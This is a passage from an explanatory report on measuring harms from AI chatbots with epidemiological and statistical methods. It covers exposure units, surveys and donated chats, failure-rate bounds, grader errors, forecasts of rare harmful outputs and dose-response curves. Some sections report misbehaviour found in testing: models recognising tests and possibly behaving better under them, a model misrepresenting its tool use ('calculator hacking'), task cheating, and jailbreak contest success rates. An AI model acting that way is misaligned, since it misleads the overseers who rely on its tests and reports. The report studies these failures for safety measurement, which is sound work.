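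In the February survey, another 10% did not know whether they had read an AI summary. People cannot report exposure they do not recognise, and AI use is even harder to recognise in messages from other people. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), 45.7% of 647 participants had used generative AI in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. A survey that asked recipients only about their own AI use would miss this exposure.

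Air pollution is also local, so researchers can compare a polluted city with a clean one. A model update can reach users everywhere at once, so there may be no unexposed group for comparison. Parikh and colleagues suggest comparing countries with different AI regulations, or the periods before and after a platform changes its safety filters. Both comparisons need care because countries differ in many other ways and platforms often change several things at once.

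For each individual, Parikh and colleagues propose recording five dimensions of exposure:

- access: the devices, internet connection and skills a person has
- tools: which AI systems they use, and through which channels
- intensity: how often and how long they use them, and whether use is rising or falling
- purpose: for example work, health advice, emotional support or entertainment
- dependency: how much they rely on AI, and how acceptable that is to the people around them

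Parikh and colleagues add three institutional dimensions: regulation, the platform's policies (such as how long it keeps conversations and what its filters block), and properties of the model (such as its biases and how often the company updates it). Two chatbots that look identical on screen can therefore expose their users to different things. The eight dimensions make a good checklist for a questionnaire, but Parikh and colleagues do not explain how to combine them into a dose.

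### Choosing a unit of dose

Suppose Ana and Ben are both 16 and both use a chatbot for 210 minutes a week. Ana does homework with it for half an hour every day. Ben uses it on Friday and Saturday nights to talk about his loneliness.

| Possible unit of dose, per week | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 210 | 210 |
| Days of use | 7 | 2 |
| Messages sent | 70 | 300 |
| Harmful outputs seen | 10 wrong maths answers | 4 replies agreeing that his friends despise him |
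| Strength of a behaviour: share of the user's mistaken claims that the chatbot endorses | 10% | 60% |

Ana and Ben are equally exposed when exposure is measured in minutes. Ana is more exposed by number of days and harmful outputs, and Ben is more exposed by number of messages and how strongly the chatbot agrees.

Research on screen time often measures use in minutes, but minutes lump different activities together. Suppose each weekly hour of use like Ben's adds 2 points to a depression score, use like Ana's has no effect, and a tenth of teenagers' chatbot time resembles Ben's while the rest resembles Ana's. A study that counted only minutes might report a rise of 0.2 points per weekly hour. This estimate would be far too low for Ben and too high for Ana, and it would go out of date if more teenagers began using chatbots as Ben does.

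Average minutes can also mislead because a few people account for much of the use. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) tracked 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 through a parental monitoring app. About a third used generative AI apps. These users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or 11 seconds, and the heaviest user averaged almost three hours. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), one of the few trials that measured adults' daily minutes, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Anyone applying that trial to the heaviest users would have to extrapolate upwards, unlike toxicologists, who have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones.

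Days of use are easier to remember than minutes, but a day with one greeting counts the same as a day with three hours of conversation. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, 2026) analysed what 3,363 users of the same monitoring app typed into chatbots. It divided the text into 42,355 "app-days", each consisting of everything one child typed into one app in one day. About 5% of app-days contained only a greeting or something equally empty.

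Counting messages or words avoids that problem, but content matters too. Children used the chatbot as a tool on 62% of app-days, while 15% involved violence and 15% sexual role-play, with some overlap. They typed the most words on app-days with violent content. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* concludes that the kind of conversations children have will probably predict well-being better than the amount, though the study did not measure well-being.

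The number of harmful outputs a person sees is closer to the harm itself, at least when the harm comes from bad advice. Researchers can count these outputs if they have the real conversations. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), researchers judged the safety of the health answers in ChatGPT histories supplied by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Asking users to do the counting would not work, because they would leave out the errors they believed, which may do the most damage. The same gap affects *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), in which 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes.

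Researchers can set the strength of a model behaviour themselves. In a three-week trial, 1,015 participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed whatever they said, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) searched the conversations for requests that the chatbot make a personal judgment or decision for the user. The rate was 5.4% with the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the balanced one. The chatbot's behaviour therefore affected what people used it for, so the strength of a behaviour and the purpose of use are not independent parts of a dose.

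An analyst could measure exposure to sycophancy by multiplying its strength by minutes of use, as pollution researchers multiply concentration by duration. The analyst would then have to assume that ten minutes with a very sycophantic chatbot does as much harm as a hundred minutes with one a tenth as sycophantic, which nobody has shown.

The right unit of exposure depends on how the harm occurs. If chatbots harm teenagers by keeping them awake, the relevant unit is minutes of use after bedtime. If chatbots harm them by reinforcing false beliefs, how strongly the chatbots agree with them matters more. Since the mechanism is mostly unknown, a study should record exposure in several units. But if researchers test five unrelated units at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 23% chance of at least one false positive, so they should choose the main unit before they see the results.

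### Surveys, logs, donated chats and app tracking

| Instrument | What researchers can record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Users and non-users, purposes, reliance on AI | Whatever people forget, misjudge or never notice |
| Platform logs | Every message and reply on one company's product | Non-users, other companies' products, most health outcomes |
| Data donation | Both sides of a person's conversations, sometimes over years | People who won't hand over their chats |
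| App tracking | Time and typing in many apps | The chatbot's replies, and use on untracked devices |

Of these instruments, only surveys can easily cover a whole population. Parikh and colleagues use the 2025 AmeriSpeak survey of 1,163 US adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. About 20% of college-educated adults used it daily, compared with 8% of those without a college education. Black adults were the most likely to use AI for health (30%, compared with 17% overall), so they may be the first to benefit from its advice or be harmed by it. However, the racial subgroups were small, and Parikh and colleagues treat these estimates as suggestive.

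Such figures go out of date quickly. NORC, the research organisation that runs AmeriSpeak, ran two surveys four months apart and found that daily AI use at work rose from 15% to 22%. Groups with less education had the biggest gains, so the education gap may already be narrower. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

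The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In February 2026, about a quarter of adults told Pew they used chatbots daily, three times the share Edelman reports for near-daily use one month later. Use cannot plausibly have fallen that far in a month, so most of the gap must come from how the pollsters measured use. Similar numbers can be just as misleading. A Census Bureau survey reported in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* also found 57%, but it counted adults who said anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) gives 50% for use in the past week.

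Some survey respondents tick boxes carelessly, so Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) includes a fictitious AI service in its list, and the polling company removes anyone who claims to use it. This catches careless answers but not honest mistakes, which are common. Research summarised in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found that Facebook users overestimate their time on the site and underestimate their number of visits. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when given the task.

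Cheng and colleagues asked 52 regular users which of eight roles they most often gave a chatbot, such as making a decision for them or laying out different perspectives, and compared their answers with their chat histories. Only 12 named the right role, and random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Some users may have understood the roles differently from the AI model that classified their messages. But people tended to underestimate how often they asked to be told what to think or do, and to overestimate how often they asked for help working it out themselves.

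Random errors in reported exposure usually make a harm look smaller. If half the variation in reported minutes is random error, the estimated effect per minute will be about half the true effect. Errors related to the outcome are more dangerous. If depressed teenagers overestimate their chatbot use and others do not, a survey can show a link between chatbot use and depression where none exists. Parikh and colleagues recommend calibrating survey answers against app tracking, which a study could do by tracking app use in a sample of its respondents.

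Platform logs avoid memory errors. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed users a short survey inside ChatGPT and linked their answers to automated analysis of their conversations. Outside researchers cannot do this without the company's cooperation. The logs also cover only people who use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

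Data donation gives outside researchers some of the same information. European privacy law entitles users to a copy of their data, and ChatGPT has an export button. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated files that include both sides of each conversation, the time of each message and the model used. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan provided 202,590 conversations spanning more than three years. These users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing platform and did not represent their countries.

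Most people who could donate do not. Cheng and colleagues found 139 eligible people, of whom 52 finished the study. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their histories. These losses bias the sample if they are not random. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the companion service Character.AI, found that heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate, so a sample of donors would underrepresent both groups. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who donates, which works only if the model includes the characteristics that matter.

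App tracking needs less effort from participants, so fewer drop out. But in both studies of the parental monitoring app, the researchers relied mainly on what children typed through a special keyboard. This largely missed time spent reading replies, so the estimate of 2.37 minutes a day is probably too low. The study of conversations also left out chatbots built into apps that mainly do something else, such as Snapchat. When a child's data were missing for a day, the researchers could not tell whether the child had used no AI or had switched keyboards. The families had all chosen to monitor their children, so these children may not be typical.

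### Exposure that changes, adapts and spreads

Unlike a solvent, a chatbot may change over the year in which exposure is measured. The donated chat histories in *How People Use ChatGPT* run from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family, so a year of "daily ChatGPT use" can include several different exposures. Researchers with exported histories can separate them because the files show which model wrote each reply. Researchers with only survey answers would have to guess the model from the dates.

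Two further problems concern the logic of measuring an effect. For Ben, attributable harm is the chatbot's effect on his depression, the difference between two outcomes:

effect on Ben = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

Here *Y*(1) is Ben's depression score if he uses the chatbot and *Y*(0) is his score if he does not. Nobody can observe both, so researchers compare groups of users and non-users. The formula assumes that each outcome is a single number, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. It requires that other people's exposure does not affect Ben, and that "uses the chatbot" means one well-defined thing. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both conditions.

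The first violation is interference. Suppose that half the pupils in a school start using companion chatbots, and their loneliness scores rise by 4 points. The other pupils now have fewer friends to talk to, and their scores rise by 3. Comparing users with non-users gives an effect of 1 point, although chatbots have raised the school's average loneliness by 3.5. Parikh and colleagues describe a similar effect through algorithms, in which one person's behaviour changes what a platform shows their friends.

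With interference, *Y*(0) has more than one possible value, because Ben's loneliness without a chatbot depends on who else has one. A class of 25 has 2²⁵, or more than 33 million, possible combinations of users and non-users. Researchers can simplify the problem by assuming that only close friends' chatbot use matters, or only the share of the class that uses chatbots. Parikh and colleagues recommend methods that use data on social networks to separate direct from indirect effects. Researchers can also compare whole schools, which captures effects between classmates. But a study of 10,000 pupils in 20 schools would have only 20 independent units, and exposure that reaches every school would still have no comparison group.

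The other violation is multiple versions of the treatment. ChatGPT stores details about a user that may be useful in later conversations, so Ana and Ben may get different answers to the same question from the same model on the same day. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined these stored memories in the histories of 80 donors. An estimated effect of "daily use" is an average over all the versions that participants received, and it may not apply to anyone else. The versions are also not assigned at random. Ben's low mood affects what he writes and therefore the replies he gets, and those replies may affect his mood.

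### A cohort study of chatbots and teenage depression

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression. It would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression, and measure their chatbot use over 12 months through surveys and app tracking. The outcome would be a new episode of depression, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a questionnaire for adolescents. The researchers would also record each participant's mental health at the start, family income and social position, social media use and relationships with peers, since any of these could affect both chatbot use and depression.

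Mood and chatbot use can affect each other from month to month, which makes ordinary statistical adjustment unreliable. If a person's use in March worsens their mood in April, which increases their use in May, then April's mood is both a result of earlier use and a cause of later use. Adjusting for April's mood removes part of the harm the study is trying to measure, but researchers who ignore it may blame the chatbot for use that low mood caused.

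The marginal structural model, one of the methods that Parikh and colleagues suggest, deals with this by weighting participants. Suppose that 80% of teenagers in a low mood use chatbots heavily the next month, compared with 30% of the rest. Among those in a low mood, each heavy user gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each light user gets 1/0.2, or 5. Among the rest, the weights are about 3.3 for heavy users and 1.4 for light users. In the weighted sample, heavy use is equally common in both mood groups, so mood no longer predicts it. The method works only if the study has measured everything important that affects both use and depression, because an unrecorded factor, such as a family crisis, could still produce a false link.

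Parikh and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Teenagers who are prone to depression may seek out chatbots, and excluding those with a diagnosis does not exclude those who are undiagnosed. The meaning of "daily use" may change when platforms change, and the chatbot itself will probably change during the year.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of missing the activities they replace. If Ben would otherwise have spent Friday night with friends, he may be worse off even if every reply he gets is harmless. Whether to count that loss depends on the decision the estimate is for, as does the choice of baseline.

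The design also leaves out teenagers who are already depressed, although chatbots may worsen their symptoms, as they apparently did for most of the Vanderbilt patients. Including these teenagers would require a second group of participants and a measure of symptom severity.

The study would also have to be large, because heavy users are rare. Suppose that 5% of teenagers become depressed in a year, that heavy chatbot use raises this to 7.5%, and that 2% of teenagers are heavy users. The study would need roughly 800 heavy users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it recruited at random, it would need about 40,000 participants to find that many. Deliberately recruiting heavy users would considerably reduce the total.

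Adding questions about AI to an existing cohort study would be cheaper than starting a new one. Born in Bradford: Age of Wonder, a study of adolescents in the north of England, has begun doing so. About three quarters of its participants had used generative AI at least occasionally, mostly for schoolwork, according to *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*. These first results are descriptive and do not yet link AI use to depression.

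## Estimating how often a system produces harmful output

Once an analyst knows how much people use a system and for what, the next input is the failure rate, the share of uses in which the system produces a specified harmful output or action. The expected number of harmful outputs is a multiplication:

expected harmful outputs = relevant uses × failure rate in those uses

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a week with a chatbot about their medicines, and 1 in 1,000 contains a dangerous dosing error. The chatbot would make such errors in about 10,000 conversations a week.

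Both factors have to refer to the same uses. An analyst who applied the 1 in 1,000 rate to every conversation would greatly overestimate the number of dosing errors. Similarly, a failure rate per reply has to be multiplied by the number of replies. This is easy to get wrong because published rates have very different denominators.

### What published rates are percentages of

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a "hallucination rate" of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That sounds as if more than half its answers are false. But the testing company counts only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

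hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as answering 79% of the questions correctly, with a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was about 57%. A less knowledgeable model that answered 40% correctly, got 12% wrong and declined the rest would have a hallucination rate of only 20%, although it would give wrong answers just as often.

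The hallucination rate is a reasonable measure of whether a model admits ignorance, but multiplying it by the number of questions people ask would be a mistake. Even the 12% does not apply to ordinary use, because *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, selected questions that leading models find hard and required the models to answer from memory. In ordinary use, people also ask plenty of easy questions, and many chatbots can search the web.

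Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, uses other denominators for the same model.

| Result for GPT-6.2 Astra | Percentage of what |
|---|---|
| Hallucination rate: 59% | Hard factual questions that the model did not answer correctly |
| Failure of safeguards against chemical misuse: 1.4% | Attempts to get past the safeguards |
| Cheating on tasks: 0.8% | Runs of ordinary tasks by the model acting as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios |

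To estimate the number of failures per week from the 1.4% rate, an analyst would need to know how many such attempts people make in a week. The number of ordinary conversations can't be used instead.

A rate also applies only to the configuration tested. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of the model without its separate biological filters rarely refused the requests in one misuse test, while the variants with all the safeguards of the public product refused every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that also refused every request.

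### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose the developer of the medicines chatbot runs 3,000 independent tests that resemble real use and finds no dangerous errors. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

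The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the system has 10 million relevant conversations a week, a test result with no failures is therefore consistent with up to about 10,000 failures a week. Lowering the bound to 10 a week would require 3 million tests without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to much larger samples. OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 conversations for *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure whose true rate is 0.003%. A failure that rare would still occur about 300 times in 10 million conversations.

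Estimates are imprecise when testing produces only a few failures. With 10 failures in 10,000 tests, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

### Repeated use and clustered failures

The chance that a person meets at least one failure in *k* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, if the uses are independent. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it grows as follows:

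| Uses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If each use of a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, people who each use it 1,000 times will see one failure on average. More than a third of them will see none, while others will see two or more.

Real failures tend to cluster, which makes the formula inaccurate. Suppose that 1% of users describe their medicines in a way that makes the chatbot fail one time in ten, and that it never fails for anyone else. The average failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. But after 100 uses each, only 1% of users have encountered a failure, instead of the 9.5% the formula gives, and each of them has encountered about ten. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but the harm may be very different if repeated bad advice is worse than a single error.

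Successes seem strongly clustered in Gray Swan's public contests, in which people try to make AI models misbehave. Alongside its November 2026 contest, Gray Swan lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, an average of about 1,260 each, with a success rate of 2.8%. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, almost anyone who made a few hundred attempts would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did, about a quarter. Many of the others may have given up early. Participants also differ in skill, and the models differ in difficulty, with a success rate per attempt of 0.3% for the hardest and 11.4% for the easiest.

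Test results also cluster. If the 3,000 tests without a failure were 100 prompts run 30 times each, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, the developer has closer to 100 independent tests. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures a week.

Running each prompt only once can miss harmful output, because a chatbot's replies vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when they took one reply to each, and at least once to 74% when they took 10,000. Two of the models also swapped places in the safety ranking at about 1,000 replies per request. A good test therefore needs repeated runs of each prompt as well as many different prompts.

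### From test prompts to real use

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests resemble real use, but they usually don't. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI and other developers choose many test prompts because they are likely to cause failures, which raises the measured rate. Test suites also miss many kinds of use, and models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests and about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate will be too low. Because these errors work in opposite directions, a raw test score may not even be an upper or lower limit on the rate in real use.

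Reweighting deals with the mix of prompts. The analyst sorts both the tests and real use into categories, and weights the failure rate *p*ⱼ in each category by that category's share of real use, *w*ⱼ:

failure rate in use = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose the medicines chatbot gets 1,000 difficult test questions, for example about patients who take five drugs at once, and 1,000 ordinary ones.

| Questions | Failures in 1,000 tests | Share of real use | Expected failures a week |
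|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 80 | 0.5% | 4,000 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 99.5% | 9,950 |

The raw failure rate is 81 in 2,000, or about 4%, which would mean 405,000 failures a week. Reweighting reduces this to about 14,000. Most of that estimate depends on a single failure among the ordinary questions, and the 95% confidence interval for that category alone runs from about 250 to 55,000 failures a week. The developer would learn more from adding ordinary questions than from adding difficult ones, although difficult ones make up much of a typical test suite.

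Reweighting also assumes that test prompts within a category fail as often as real ones, but small differences in wording can make this assumption false. Angell and colleagues had another AI system reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

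Williams and colleagues sample from real use instead of using categories. They take ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After the new model's release, they run the same grader on real conversations and compare the rates.

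In 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, while OpenAI's tests on challenging prompts did so 7 times. The method's forecasts of the rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, and the method was closer than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories.

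The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, because GPT-5.4 also behaved differently when they reran it on its own conversations. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

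For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, so developers need to keep measuring after release. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of the variation during service. The figures exclude business customers and conversations with attached files, where failure rates may differ.

Outside researchers have no access to such conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. For three recent models, the estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for failures involving agents (models that carry out longer tasks with tools) as for other categories. Old chats contain few such tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*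 (2026) includes a forecast based instead on employees' sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Errors by automated graders

Most of these studies use an AI model to grade replies, because hundreds of thousands are too many for people to read. As with OpenAI's detection of signs of psychosis, most of the replies a grader flags may be false alarms when failures are rare.

Suppose that 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful. A grader catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless replies, which adds 100 false alarms. It reports 108 failures, about eleven times the true number. An analyst who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

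true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.00108 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or about 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. But if the analyst believed the false alarm rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would more than double. Measuring a false alarm rate that precisely would require hand-checking an enormous number of replies.

Having people read all 108 flagged replies and throw out the 100 false alarms is much easier than finding the two harmful replies that the grader missed among almost 100,000 others. If people read 1,000 of the unflagged replies and found no harmful ones, the upper bound from the 3/*n* rule would still be about 300 missed failures.

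Using the same grader before and after release does not correct its errors. If it misses a certain kind of lie in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the later measurement perfectly even though both are too low. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as outputs of a fixed measurement procedure that may be imperfect.

The accuracy of these estimates also depends on whether the grader can see the model's written reasoning. Outside researchers generally cannot read this reasoning in full, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated their analysis without showing it to the grader. The average error for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning may reveal doubts that the answer leaves out.

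### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. For such cases, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record.

Their method starts from the fact that each query has its own probability *p* of producing the harmful output, even if the first reply is harmless. The more queries people send, the riskier the riskiest one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the share *S* with a score above ψ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

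ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the forecast might look like this:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gives a harmful reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180 | Forecast |
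| 100,000 | 10^−1.69, or about 1 in 50 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters. The 1,000 test queries could easily produce no harmful reply, but they still contain enough information to make a forecast for 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were that close. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This comparison is probably more important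 for safety, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment counted any reply that contained a key term. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

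The riskiest query matters most when a single harmful answer could be catastrophic. For the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, Jones and colleagues extend the earlier formula to queries with unequal risks:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance that a system produces at least one harmful output across many queries can be high even if no single query is very risky. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

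The method needs a good estimate of the probability that each query produces a harmful reply, and drawing thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then weight the replies to correct for the change. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version as from the original counts as one thousandth of a reply. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The technique requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can use it only on open models.

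They also used these estimates to forecast the worst case among queries they had set aside, and the forecasts were close. But the test was fairly easy because they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the queries they set aside were rewordings of requests they had already used to make the forecast.

Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test queries and their simulated deployment from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers adjust their queries to the model and that people put more capable models to new uses. If no query in the sample resembles a new use, extrapolating from the sample will not show how often the model fails in that use.

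## Estimating how harm changes with dose

A count of harmful outputs does not measure how many people come to harm. For harms that build up with repeated use, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, the analyst also needs a dose-response relationship, like the solvent's risk of 5 in a million for each microgram a day. Researchers have drawn dose-response curves for chatbots, using minutes of use or the strength of a model behaviour as the dose.

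### Fitting a curve and finding a benchmark dose

Suppose researchers randomly assign 4,000 adults to use a companion chatbot for 0, 30, 60 or 120 minutes a day for a year, and count how many become severely lonely.

| Minutes a day | Severely lonely, out of 1,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 30 | 80 | 8% |
| 60 | 110 | 11% |
| 120 | 170 | 17% |

To fit a curve, analysts choose a formula with a few unknown numbers and find the values that bring it closest to the data. These invented results lie exactly on a straight line that starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a minute. Real data are messier, so analysts try several formulas. Adding terms never worsens the fit, so they compare formulas using measures that penalise each extra term, such as the Akaike information criterion.

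The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches a chosen amount of harm, called the benchmark response. For yes-or-no outcomes, regulators often choose an increase of 10%. If that means ten percentage points, the benchmark dose here is 100 minutes a day.

A different 4,000 people would have given slightly different counts, so the slope is uncertain. The steepest slope reasonably compatible with these counts is about 0.118 points a minute, which reaches ten points at about 85 minutes. That time is the benchmark dose's 95% lower confidence limit, and regulators usually start from this limit to be cautious. If the trial had found the same percentages with only 200 people per group, the limit would have been about 71 minutes.

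The older method looks for the highest dose with no observed adverse effect, so a small study makes the chatbot look safer. With 200 people per group, the difference between 5% and 8% is not statistically significant, so 30 minutes a day would count as a dose with no observed effect. With 1,000 per group, the same difference is significant, and 30 minutes would not count. Under the benchmark dose method, a small study instead makes the chatbot look more dangerous.

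The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) recommends using benchmark doses alongside the older method. Different software can give different answers from the same data, and regulators disagree about the settings. The European Food Safety Authority averages several models, while EPA prefers to pick the one that fits best. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, the European default benchmark response is a 5% change, whereas EPA defines it in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. Benchmark dose modelling works best with several dose levels and a response that grows steadily across them.

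### Minutes of use in a trial of 981 people

The invented trial supports a causal reading because it randomly assigns people's minutes of chatbot use. Each group contains about the same share of people who were already lonely, recently divorced or out of work, so only the minutes differ systematically. If people chose their own minutes, the curve would reflect both the chatbot's effect on them and their reasons for using it.

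In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomised the mode and kind of chatbot conversation but not the amount of use. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study and met its participation rules.

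Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, ranging from about 1 to 28. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with daily life).

| Outcome at week four | Scale | Difference for one standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.034 |
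| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.040 |

The 0.034 in the last column is the difference in loneliness per standard deviation of daily time, because Fang and colleagues converted daily time to standard deviations before fitting the model. If a standard deviation is about 3 minutes, which fits the range of use, each extra minute is associated with about 0.011 more points of loneliness, and reading 0.034 as a rate per minute would overstate the slope threefold. The link is weak on either reading, since participants' loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77.

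The regression behind these figures also seems to count every participant five times. Its degrees of freedom match 4,905 observations, although the 981 participants each have only one final score. If so, the standard errors are less than half their proper size. The links with daily time would remain significant after a correction, but most of the differences that the March 2025 version reported between the assigned conditions would not. A separate analysis in the same paper, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same people, shows no significant effect of any condition on the four outcomes. Fang and colleagues later revised their abstract to report no significant effects of the conditions.

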